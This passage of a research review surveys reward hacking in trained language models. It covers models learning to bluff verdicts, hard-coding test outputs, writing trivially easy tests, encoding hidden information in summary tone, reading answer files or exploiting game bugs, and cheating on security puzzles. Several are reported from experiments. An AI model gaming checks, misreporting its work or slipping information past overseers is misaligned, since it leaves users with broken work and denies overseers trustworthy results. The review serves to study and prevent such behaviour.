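In every mixed group, the expected push is towards the bluff if *b* is larger than *pr*, and towards the attempt if it is smaller, so the baseline prediction is that honesty survives training when *pr*/*b* > 1. This is the shortcut inequality with no penalty for using tokens, no audits and a different reward for each method.

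Suppose an attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.66 and earns *r* = 1.4 when it does, while a bluff always earns *b* = 1. An attempt then earns 0.66 × 1.4 = 0.924 on average, less than a bluff, so training should favour bluffing. In a group of four bluffs and four attempts, the expected mean is 0.962, with bluffs 0.038 above it and attempts, on average, 0.038 below. Single groups vary. If three of the four attempts produce working counterexamples, the mean is 1.025 and the bluffs fall slightly below it. If only two do, the mean is 0.85 and the bluffs are well above it. Over many groups, the small average difference should push the model towards bluffing. To reverse this, the model would have to succeed more than 71% of the time, or the designers would have to raise *r*/*b* above 1.52.

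The comparison leaves out the functions that really are correct. There CORRECT is the right verdict, and when training reinforces it, the model also becomes more likely to say CORRECT about broken functions. Bottman and Oblomkov show that one small GRPO update makes the model more honest about broken functions exactly when

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

The term *p̃* is the success rate of counterexamples, averaged over broken functions. Functions for which the model still gives both verdicts get the most weight, because the model learns nothing from a group in which every verdict is the same. If *h* is the probability of BUGGY, the weight is *h*(1 − *h*), which is 0.25 when *h* is 50% and about 0.01 when *h* is 99%.

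The term κ is the pull from correct functions:

$$\kappa = \frac{c}{b} \cdot \frac{W_o}{W_t} \cdot s$$

*W<sub>o</sub>* and *W<sub>t</sub>* are the sums of those weights over correct and broken functions, and *c* is how much higher the reward is for the right verdict than for the wrong one on correct functions. The coupling *s* is how strongly an update on a correct function changes the verdict on a broken one, compared with an update on another broken function. The proof assumes small steps and replaces each item's influence on another with an average.

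If the designers raise *r*/*b* to 1.6 and *p̃* is still 0.66, the left side becomes 1.056, enough to pass the baseline. But if κ starts at 1, the left side would have to exceed 2, so the model bluffs more at first. It starts bluffing less only when κ has dropped below 0.056.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the baseline in seven conditions. Four use Datalog, a simple logic language in which the model must say whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. It can support DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. Claiming DERIVABLE without a valid proof earns a reward of *b*, so the model is bluffing if it makes that claim when the goal does not follow. Two of the four start from "sharpened" models, which had already trained under a reward for valid proofs and lists only. Two more conditions use the code task. The last uses school mathematics, where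 saying "I don't know" earns the guaranteed reward, and collapse means falsely claiming ignorance. A run survives if the model still gives the honest verdict at least 60% of the time where bluffing is possible, and collapses if the figure is 20% or less.

| Condition | *p* before training | *pr*/*b* at which every run collapsed | *pr*/*b* at which every run survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two-level proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
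| Same, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three-level proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Same, sharpened | 0.77 | no collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Mathematics with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run above 1 ended in collapse, which is a good result for a rule with no fitted constants. But the rule is less precise than this suggests. The gap for the code models runs from 0.95 to 2.00, and most of the entries at either end are each based on a single run. In two conditions, models below 1 did not collapse, although the baseline predicts that they should.

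### The race, the dip and the ceiling

Those survivors got better at the task during training. To show that this improvement was why they survived, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control called the lottery. It rewards honest attempts at random, with a probability equal to the model's starting success rate, so the expected reward starts out the same as with the real checker but doesn't rise as the model improves. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five runs with the real checker survived, two ended undecided and two collapsed. All nine lottery runs collapsed.

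Below the threshold, honesty therefore depends on whether the remaining attempts improve before bluffs replace them. On the two-level puzzles at *pr*/*b* = 0.95, the success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the current ratio above 1. All four runs with the checker fell towards bluffing and then recovered to 68–85% honesty.

The example with *p* = 0.66 is close to a real case, the three-level puzzles at *r*/*b* = 1.39. Before running it, Bottman and Oblomkov recorded a prediction that each run with the checker had a 4–13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived. Their honesty fell to 4–15% by step 40 and rose to 20–47% by step 160, while the lottery runs ended at 0.2% or less.

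Just above the threshold, honesty falls before it recovers, as the refined condition implies. On the two-level puzzles, honesty in the runs at 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to 84–94% in early evaluations, then returned to 94–98%. On code, it fell nearly to zero and was still rising in the 1.25 runs when training ended. A developer who stopped such a run early would wrongly conclude that the reward trains models to bluff.

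Removing correct functions from training makes κ zero, and in the only run without them, the dip disappeared. By step 10 the model recognised 92% of broken functions, compared with 26% in the ordinary run, but by step 30 it did not call any correct function correct.

Too generous a reward for finding bugs does similar damage. The push towards BUGGY on broken functions spills over onto correct ones, and it wins there once *p̃r*/*b* passes a ceiling of

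$$1 + \frac{W_o\,c}{s'\,W_t\,b}$$

where *s*′ is the coupling in the opposite direction. For both code models, measurements before training put the ceiling at a *pr*/*b* of about 2.2. At a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of correct functions correct, about as many as before training. At 3, the figures were 45% and 52%, so both called about half of correct functions buggy. Paying more for checked honesty helps only up to a point, and on code that point comes at almost the same ratio as the one that avoids the dip.

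The proposed remedy is a schedule called "generous, then cut". The developer first trains with the real checker at a ratio safely above 1, so that the model's success rate rises and the pull from the other items fades. The developer can cut the reward once the success rate *p* multiplied by the *target* ratio *r*/*b* exceeds 1. On the three-level puzzles, this first phase, or sharpening, raised *p* from 0.66 to 0.77. At *r*/*b* = 1.39, that raised the product from 0.92 to 1.07, and all three sharpened runs stayed at least 67% honest throughout. The three runs that trained at the same payoffs from the start fell to 4–15% honest.

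The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the training runs were short. The training also didn't divide by the standard deviation. The standard version of GRPO does, which would lower the predicted threshold on the two-level puzzles to *r* = *b*, so a developer can't assume the threshold is 1 in another training setup without working it out again.

### How correctness falls while reward rises

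In these experiments the checker never accepted a bad counterexample. The bluff earned reward because one verdict went unchecked. Ordinary checkers also accept wrong work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses how those errors affect reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check supplies the reward. In one task it discusses, models must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Trained models often list each example's label instead of stating a rule, and this passes because the checker tests only the labels.

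Let *p* now stand for the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and *q* for the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The reward is *p*, while the share of correct answers is *p*(1 − *q*). If *p* rises from 60% to 80% while *q* rises from 20% to 50%, reward goes up by 20 points and correctness falls from 48% to 40%. In general, correctness is falling whenever

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

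where the dots mean rates of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more answers.

Two mechanisms can make *q* grow. First, when more of the accepted answers are wrong, wrong answers contribute more to each update, so reward hacking can reinforce itself. Second, learning to do the job properly can also make the shortcut easier. Suppose that studying the failing test closely helps the agent write real repairs but helps it write special cases even more. Rewarding real repairs then strengthens a skill that mostly benefits special cases. If the skill helps real repairs more, this second effect can outweigh the first and *q* can shrink. The direction can change during training, so a low *q* at the start does not guarantee a low *q* later.

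Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot reveal the problem. Even a record of every prompt, answer, verdict and gradient would be identical in a world where the shipping company really did have a separate price for parcels of exactly 25 kilograms, because the checker would have accepted the same patches. No program that reads only the record can tell the two worlds apart, or guarantee fewer accepted errors without sometimes losing correct answers. A person who recognizes that the patch is fake is using knowledge of shipping prices that the verdicts do not contain. Audits during training add this kind of knowledge.

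The proofs treat learning as a smooth process and assume a fixed checker that never rejects correct work. Moya and colleagues also saw reward rise and correctness fall when they trained an actual language model.

### Is the trained model a rational agent?

None of these mechanisms requires a model that wants anything. It is still useful to call the trained model a rational agent if this means that its behaviour is consistent with some objective. Economists make such "as-if" claims about consumers and test them by *revealed preference*, checking whether one stable ranking could explain a set of choices. An agent fails this test if it chooses honest work over a shortcut, the shortcut over giving up, and giving up over honest work.

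A more useful version of the test for the shortcut model varies the penalty per token. Suppose an agent takes the special case when the penalty is low and does the full repair when it is high, with everything else unchanged. Since the repair uses more tokens, no fixed trade-off between reward and tokens can produce both choices. The experimenter can conclude this without knowing λ. Passing the test proves less than failing it, because a collection of habits can also produce consistent choices over the range of penalties that shaped it.

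*Honesty Is a Race* contains good evidence for the habit view. Two runs on the two-level puzzles at *pr*/*b* = 0.93 differed only in their random seeds, yet only one survived. On the three-level puzzles, the sharpened model earned more reward from honest attempts than it would have from bluffing. The unsharpened model, under the same payoffs, was still mostly bluffing after 160 steps. An agent that picked the highest-reward policy it could learn would have kept making honest attempts. The training algorithm only compares the answers it has just sampled, so it can abandon a method that would have earned more with practice. Comparing payoffs predicts the direction of the next update quite well, but it doesn't show that the finished model has found the best policy or is looking for one.

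Before training began, Bottman and Oblomkov also fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. In the collapsed models, the probe still ranked a derivable puzzle against an underivable one correctly 92–99% of the time. So these models still encoded which puzzles were derivable, but their outputs no longer reflected it. This justifies the word "bluff", but an output habit would explain the result as well as a plan to collect *b* would.

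An experimenter can separate the two readings by changing what a model believes about its reward and checking whether its behaviour changes to match. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its work, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a compact way of building lists in Python and users prefer explicit loops. In the other's, these preferences are reversed. The score is the difference in how often the two copies use the compact form. An earlier version that changed only the grader's preference didn't work, because models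 inferred that everyone else shared it. The researchers tested the contrasting version on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please on short Python tasks.

They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. Over 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. In another test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. A late snapshot broke it 87% of the time if its documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% if they said that the grader rewards honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. The late snapshot's rate was already close to 87% before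 it read any documents, so the main effect of the documents was to lower the rate when they said that the grader rewards honesty. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training on reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

A habit triggered only by how a coding task looks would not change this way when the documents changed. But finding out what the grader rewards and doing it may itself be a habit, general enough to work on new tasks. Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish models that value reward for itself from models that pursue it as a means to something else, and they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their experiment shows that beliefs about reward can steer a model, which the as-if reading requires, but it does not measure whether the model weighs reward against the compute it uses.

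*Physics of RL*, which analyses a toy model, offers an explanation for why training would produce a strategy as general as reasoning about reward when a special case is easier. A trick that suits one kind of task is reinforced only when that task comes up, while reasoning about reward can be reinforced on all of them. If the tasks are varied enough, reasoning about reward can become dominant even if it was very rare at the start. A comment on *Physics of RL* adds that some motivations may win because they improve their reward faster, which is also how honest attempts win Bottman and Oblomkov's race. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They report verifying it in experiments on several models and training pipelines.

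However, motivations other than reward-seeking can also earn high reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motivations that training would favour about equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. A coding agent might special-case the 25-kilogram test because a failing test with one expected number triggers that response, or because it expects the grader to accept the patch. The patch would be the same in either case. If the company then announced that it would audit repairs, an agent with the second motivation might change its behaviour at once, while one with the first would probably carry on until it was retrained.

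## Objectives that reward only part of the work

An agent can fix the shipping bug correctly and still cut corners. Suppose its new code charges the right price for every parcel, but the agent has pasted the same formula into four files and left misleading comments in place. The test checks only the price, so the agent can pass without exploiting a loophole. It put its effort into what the test rewards and neglected the rest. This kind of corner-cutting is a matter of degree, and economists had a theory of it long before language models existed.

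### Paying teachers by test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Which side is right depends on how teaching those basic skills and teaching the rest compete for a teacher's effort.

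In the model, the employer pays an amount *a* for each unit of measured output. Teaching basic skills raises the scores, while nobody can measure the teaching of higher-order thinking. If the scores contain no random error and the teacher does some of both, the best payment is

$$a = B_1 - B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

*B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are what the employer gains from a little more teaching of basic skills and of thinking skills. *C*<sub>12</sub> is how much harder it gets for the teacher to teach one as they teach more of the other, and *C*<sub>22</sub> is how much harder it gets to teach thinking skills as they do more of it. Suppose *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are both 1. If *C*<sub>12</sub> is zero, the employer should pay the full 1 for teaching basic skills. If *C*<sub>12</sub> is half of *C*<sub>22</sub>, the payment should fall to 0.5, because a higher one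 would pull too much effort away from thinking skills. If teaching one makes the other easier, *C*<sub>12</sub> is negative and the payment should exceed 1.

When only part of a job can be measured, it is sometimes best to offer no incentive pay. Suppose a homeowner can see whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure attention to detail, and a job done without any attention to detail is worthless. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the homeowner should then pay a fixed wage. Their proof assumes that the builder will do a certain amount of work for no extra pay and doesn't mind how to divide it between speed and detail. Even a small bonus for speed would lead such a builder to put all their effort into speed.

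### Splitting a fixed budget

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry this theory over to AI. The quality of a piece of work has *N* dimensions, such as accuracy, clarity and safety, and the evaluation measures *K* of them. The agent divides a fixed effort budget *B* among all *N*, and more effort on a dimension improves it with diminishing returns. The designer gives dimension *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the evaluation rewards it with a weight *r<sub>i</sub>*. The agent behaves as if its own weights were

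$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \alpha r_i + (1-\alpha)w_i & \text{if dimension } i \text{ is measured} \\ (1-\alpha)w_i & \text{if it is not} \end{cases}$$

Here α, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the measured reward influences the agent, and 1 − α is how far the agent has adopted the designer's priorities. Wang and Huang write α as λ, but their λ is unrelated to the price of compute. They suggest estimating α by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

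As an illustration, suppose the designer values two dimensions equally, with weights of 1, and the evaluation measures and rewards only the first, also with a weight of 1. Quality is the square root of effort, *B* is 100 and α is 0.8, so the agent's weights are 1 and 0.2. With square roots, the best split of effort is proportional to the squares of the weights, which gives 1 to 0.04, or about 96 to 4. The agent achieves a total value of √96 + √4 ≈ 11.8, compared with √50 + √50 ≈ 14.1 for the ideal 50/50 split. Someone watching only the measured dimension would see quality rise from 7.1 to 9.8 and conclude that the work had improved.

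The loss depends heavily on α:

| Pull of the measured reward (α) | Effort on measured / unmeasured dimension | Total value | Shortfall from the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 61 / 39 | 14.06 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 13.4 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 96 / 4 | 11.8 | 17% |
| 0.95 | 99.75 / 0.25 | 10.5 | 26% |

A larger budget doesn't change how the agent splits its effort. If *B* rises to 400, both qualities double, but the agent still spends 96% of its effort on the measured one and still falls 17% short of what it could achieve. The split stays the same because quality is the square root of effort. If quality is instead ln(1 + *e*), where *e* is effort, an agent with the same weights and a budget of 4 spends nothing on the unmeasured dimension, while one with a budget of 100 spends 16% there. That share keeps rising with the budget but never passes one sixth.

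The fixed budget also matters, because more effort on one dimension leaves less for the other. If the designer doubles the reward on the measured dimension while *B* stays at 100, effort on the unmeasured dimension drops from 3.8 to 1.2. If the agent has no fixed budget and is instead penalized 0.05 per unit of effort for the compute it uses, it spends 4 units on the unmeasured dimension both before and after the change, and the extra effort on the measured dimension adds to the total.

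### How inevitable is the neglect?

Wang and Huang call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". In their proof, the ratio of the agent's weight to the designer's is 1 − α for every unmeasured dimension and higher for every measured one, so effort moves away from whatever the evaluation leaves out. The direction is right given their model, but the table shows that the loss can be trivial or even zero. If the budget is tiny and a measured dimension matters far more than the rest, even the ideal plan may put no effort into the others, and the agent does no worse. Wang and Huang overlook this case in their general statement.

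The argument depends mainly on the assumption that some valued dimension has no influence on the score. Wang and Huang present this as the weaker assumption that an evaluation reports fewer numbers than quality has dimensions. But a single number can reflect every dimension. If the score in the example were the sum of both qualities, the agent would split its effort 50/50 and lose nothing. Finite evaluation therefore doesn't make neglect inevitable. Omissions do make it likely, and some should be expected because it is hard to list everything that makes code good.

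Overlap between dimensions weakens the result further. An agent that passes strict tests by tracing the overcharge to its cause may also write clearer code. Wang and Huang accept that such effort can benefit unmeasured qualities, but argue that some neglect remains unless the overlap is perfect.

An earlier theorem, from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), concerns when a proxy is safe however hard an agent optimises it. The paper calls a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies (ways of behaving) such that the proxy ranks the first higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. In its example, a robot should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable,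 as long as the robot cleans each room completely or not at all.

That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, with a probability of 60%, and another cleans the attic with a probability of 50% and always cleans the kitchen. The two-room proxy ranks the first robot higher, at 0.6 to 0.5, although their true values are 0.6 and 1.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all randomised policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. But for any finite set of policies that differ in what they do, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true reward does.

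The theorem shows that unhackable proxies are rare, but not that agents will hack the others. A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never produce either one. Skalse and colleagues point out that a dishwashing reward counts as hackable because it would give no credit for solving climate change, even though an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that.

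### Forecasting what an agent will neglect

If designers know their own weights and the evaluation's, they can try to forecast the neglect before they deploy an agent. Wang and Huang's *distortion index* is the ratio from their proof:

$$D_i = \frac{\tilde{w}_i}{w_i}$$

The index equals α*r<sub>i</sub>*/*w<sub>i</sub>* + 1 − α for a measured dimension and 1 − α for an unmeasured one. Designers can estimate *r<sub>i</sub>* by slightly changing one quality of an answer and seeing how the score changes, and *w<sub>i</sub>* by asking experts or users. For instance, if human raters can't tell a pleasing error from an unwelcome truth, the reward for pleasing the user will be too high relative to its value, and the index predicts flattery.

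Wang and Huang claim that an agent overinvests in a measured dimension when its index is above 1 and underinvests when it is below 1, but the worked example contradicts this. The measured dimension has an index of 1, yet it receives 96 units of effort instead of 50. If its reward weight fell to 0.5, its index would be 0.6 and it would still receive 90. The index is informative only for comparing dimensions. With square-root quality, effort relative to the ideal is proportional to the square of the index, so the dimension with the lowest index has the largest proportional cut in effort. The index also doesn't cover qualities that nobody thought to list.

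Wang and Huang also argue that giving agents more tools shrinks the share of quality that anyone measures. The agent has to use each tool correctly and also combine tools correctly, so the number of dimensions grows at least as fast as

$$N(T) \ge T + \varphi\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

where *T* is the number of tools and φ is the share of pairs that interact. If every pair interacts, 5 tools give 15 things to get right and 20 tools give 210. A team that can afford three checks per tool covers all 15 in the first case and 60 of the 210, or 29%, in the second. As long as spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the measured share tends to zero.

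This assumes that each interaction needs its own check. A single test of the final shipping price covers reading, editing and running files, which slows the decline in the share of dimensions measured. The argument also ignores how much each dimension matters. A falling share of measured dimensions doesn't imply a growing loss, although Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking grows "without bound". With one measured dimension, equal values and α = 0.8, the shortfall from the ideal is 17% for two dimensions in total and 24% for ten, but only 7% for a hundred, because the same reward on a single dimension can't draw much effort away from 99 others. Wang and Huang propose a direct test: giving one model larger and larger sets of tools to see whether the qualities nobody scores get worse.

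### Measuring what was missing

Training with *rubrics* provides better evidence. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for an answer. A judge model decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is their share of the total weight. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, trained a small Qwen model this way and sorted the criteria for chat into five dimensions. The total score kept rising, but the score for conciseness fell steadily because the model met more of the other criteria by listing redundant or irrelevant material.

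Rewarding only part of the work can make answers much worse. In the medical consultations studied in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training raised the answers' coverage by 5 points. Their appropriateness, measured on criteria held out from training, fell by 28 points to less than half its starting level. Two judge models compared answers without seeing a rubric. One preferred the untrained model's answers in about two thirds of pairs, and the other preferred them in nearly all pairs.

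A stronger checker solves only part of this problem, because even a reliable one can't enforce criteria that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found this limit in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. At regular intervals during training, they asked three stronger models whether the answers really met the criteria that the checker had just begun to credit. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% with a weak checker, and stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. But even after training with the strong checker, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

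These results match the direction that the multitask model predicts, but they don't confirm its mechanism. None of the experiments measured effort. The multitask model also assumes that work on one dimension affects the others only by using up effort they would have received, whereas padding an answer makes it less concise however much effort the agent has to spare.

Rebalancing the reward helps. Xia and colleagues compared the answers in each training group separately on every dimension and then averaged the results with equal weights, so that a dimension with two criteria counted as much as one with ten. Late in training, the average score on a chat benchmark was 72.5, against 67.4 with the ordinary rubric reward, and on a set of hard science questions it was 49.7 against 40.7. With the medical rubrics, which were already more balanced, the gain was only 1.9 points, about the same as from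 dropping criteria at random. The total rubric score rose equally fast under both methods, so slower training does not explain the difference.

Equal weights can't reward a dimension that the rubric leaves out. For chat, Xia and colleagues therefore added a model trained on people's overall preferences, subtracted the part of its score that the rubric already explained, and rewarded the remainder. This worked better than training on a single reward or adding the two together. But the preference model is also a proxy, and it brings in any errors in people's preferences.

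If designers can't measure a neglected quality, they can weaken the reward that competes with it. In the two-dimension example, cutting the reward weight from 1 to 0.25 moves the split from 96/4 to 80/20 and raises the value from 11.8 to 13.4. But the example assumes the agent's skill is fixed, whereas a real model also learns from the reward. A weak reward, like the builder's fixed wage, suits an agent that would do decent work without it. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to divide the work by how measurable it is. A developer could reward one agent strongly for passing tests and leave the code's structure and documentation to another agent whose reward doesn't depend on them.

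### Rewarding approved steps

The advice so far assumes the evaluation is fixed, but some agents can influence how they are scored. An agent that writes its own tests, for example, could already make them less informative. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable agents will spend part of their effort making evaluation less informative, though they offer only a partial argument.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied such an agent in *MONA* (2025). A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code that was scored on those tests. A judge rewarded the tests for being valid and correct but not for covering the problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then trivial code that passed them. Its measured reward was high, but its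 code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back.

Their remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, changes which rewards each step can earn. Ordinary training credits an action with all the rewards that follow it, so easy tests gain from the high code score they make possible. MONA chooses the action *a* in state *s* that maximises only

$$r^{I}(s,a) + r^{A}(s,a)$$

where *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward and *r<sup>A</sup>* is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action looks for the rest of the task, made without seeing how things turn out. Writing easy tests then earns nothing from the code score. The MONA model had a lower measured reward than the ordinary one but did better on the held-out tests.

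*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* recommends checking agents' individual steps, since rewarding only the final state doesn't constrain the steps before it. The test-writing experiment shows that such checks may not be enough. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, but the ordinary model still learned to cheat because its training also credited earlier steps with later rewards.

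MONA has serious limits. It doesn't prevent single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of hard-coding the expected test outputs, which is what the line about 25-kilogram parcels does. MONA also fails if approval depends on results. In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary. When the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model decided from each summary, the trained model learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. MONA can also reduce performance, because an overseer won't approve a brilliant step that looks like a mistake. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on systems of the time and recommended closer monitoring instead.

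MONA also needs a good source of approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used a small grid world where an agent is meant to push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score with two. Agents given ordinary training used the camera trick 91.5% of the time. With perfect approval, MONA agents did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. When Heath replaced perfect approval with a model that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour, the best agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, so its failures may be due more to the short training than to learned approval.

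## Whether difficulty and effort predict shortcuts in practice

To test the shortcut model on finished AI systems, a researcher has to make either the honest task harder or the loophole easier to reach, without changing the other. The researcher also has to know when an agent has used the loophole, but both people and models make mistakes when they look for cheating in transcripts. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided these mistakes in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* by planting the loopholes themselves.

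The experiment used text versions of familiar games and gave the agent a simulated file system to explore while it played. In Wordle, the player guesses a secret five-letter word. One planted loophole is a file that contains the word. Another is a bug in the game's source code, and the agent can read that code. If a guess is too short, the game fills in the missing letters from the secret word, so guessing the single letter "a" reveals the other four. A program flags the run whenever the agent opens the file or triggers the bug. Exploring the files uses tokens but no turns.

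### Harder games

The main experiment tested five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5) on three games, each at five levels of difficulty. Each model played each level of each game ten times, for a total of 750 games. Wordle got harder as the number of guesses fell from six to two. In Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one, the stack grew from three disks to seven. In the 15-puzzle, a sliding-tile game, the number of random moves used to shuffle the board rose from 5 to 50.

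Hacking increased with every step in difficulty for most of the 15 pairings of model and game. Each rate is based on only ten plays, too few to measure it well, since a true rate of 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. The evidence for the trend is therefore how often it recurs across the pairings.

The games test different parts of the model. In Wordle, having two guesses instead of six makes honest play less likely to succeed but doesn't make it more work. In Tower of Hanoi, the work grows with the number of disks. Moving three disks legally takes at least 7 moves, and moving seven takes at least 127. An agent that exploits the planted bug, which lets it put large disks on small ones, needs only 5 moves for three disks and 13 for seven, so the bug saves 2 moves at the easiest level and 114 at the hardest.

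Tower of Hanoi also has an innocent explanation. A weak player sometimes makes an illegal move by mistake, and the program flags it as a hack. If 1% of an agent's moves were accidentally illegal, it would trigger the bug in about 7% of 7-move games and 72% of 127-move games without any intention to cheat. Wordle is a better test because its harder levels give the agent fewer chances to submit a short word by accident. In a two-guess game that Roth and colleagues reproduce, the model read the source code, worked out how the short-word bug would reveal the answer, and then deliberately opened the file with the answer in it anyway.

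### Better-hidden loopholes

The complementary experiment kept Wordle's difficulty fixed and made the answer file harder to reach, in six steps. At the easiest level, the prompt told the agent where the file was. At higher levels, the agent had to list the contents of its folder, then search subfolders full of decoys. At the hardest level, the file was encrypted and the key was in a different folder. Each of the five models played 30 times at each level, and hacking fell as the file became harder to reach. Qwen and Kimi opened the file in every game when the prompt gave its location and never at any other level.

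The model predicts this, and Qwen and Kimi even seem to switch abruptly, as it predicts for a single task. But an agent that never looks in the folder hasn't weighed the effort of cheating against the benefit, and may not know there is anything to find. And at the easiest level, an agent that has just learned where the solution is could reasonably take this as permission to read it. A cleaner experiment would tell every agent where the encrypted file is, forbid opening it, and vary only how much work the decryption takes.

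### How much the models differ

Roth and colleagues also ran 12 models on a benchmark of 21 games, some of them against an opponent. The two-player games have their own loopholes: a file that reveals the opponent's private instructions and another that lets the agent insert text into what the opponent sees. A run of three games counts as a hack if the agent uses a loophole in any of them. The average hack rate, with the four kinds of loophole weighted equally, was 17.2%. Rates for individual models ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

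A model's average hack rate is a poor guide to what it will do with a particular loophole. GPT-5.4 never opened a solution file but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read the opponent's instructions in 60% of runs but tampered with what the opponent saw in only 5.7%. Skill doesn't predict hacking in any simple way either. Among games played without hacking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest win rate (58%) and Gemma 4 31B had the lowest (40%), yet both had hack rates of about 9%. The shortcut model allows for this, since a weak agent may fail to find a loophole that a strong one doesn't need. But it can't explain why Grok, whose win rate without hacking was about average, hacked three times as often as either.

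### Prohibitions and threats

The model has no term for an instruction, yet all five AI models hacked less when Roth and colleagues told them to follow the rules. Explicitly forbidding hacks and unintended behaviour reduced hacking further but did not stop it.

An instruction can work by making clear what counts as cheating. The ordinary Wordle prompt tells the agent how to play but does not forbid reading other files. In one game, Gemini decided not to use the short-word bug because doing so would break the rules, then started looking for where the game stored the secret word. A model that reasons this way respects one boundary but misses or ignores a related one.

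Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran a larger test of prohibitions, giving 22 models 23 cybersecurity puzzles under three prompts. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a secret string by breaking into a practice system. With no warning, models cheated in 33.0% of runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. With the harshest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, they cheated in 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test's own infrastructure, as one would expect if a warning makes some loopholes less attractive than others. The warnings seemed to increase cheating in four models, but each model tried each puzzle only once per prompt, so a single extra cheat raises a model's rate by more than four percentage points.

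Knowing that a prohibition blocks the loopholes it lists is of limited use to a developer who can't list them all. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) moves the planted-loophole method to coding and command-line tasks, partly to test whether prompts also prevent exploits that their writers did not anticipate.

Threats had much less effect than prohibitions. Roth and colleagues told some agents that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, and told others that another model would replace them if they lost. Hack rates hardly changed, though Claude and Gemini hacked less under more pressure.

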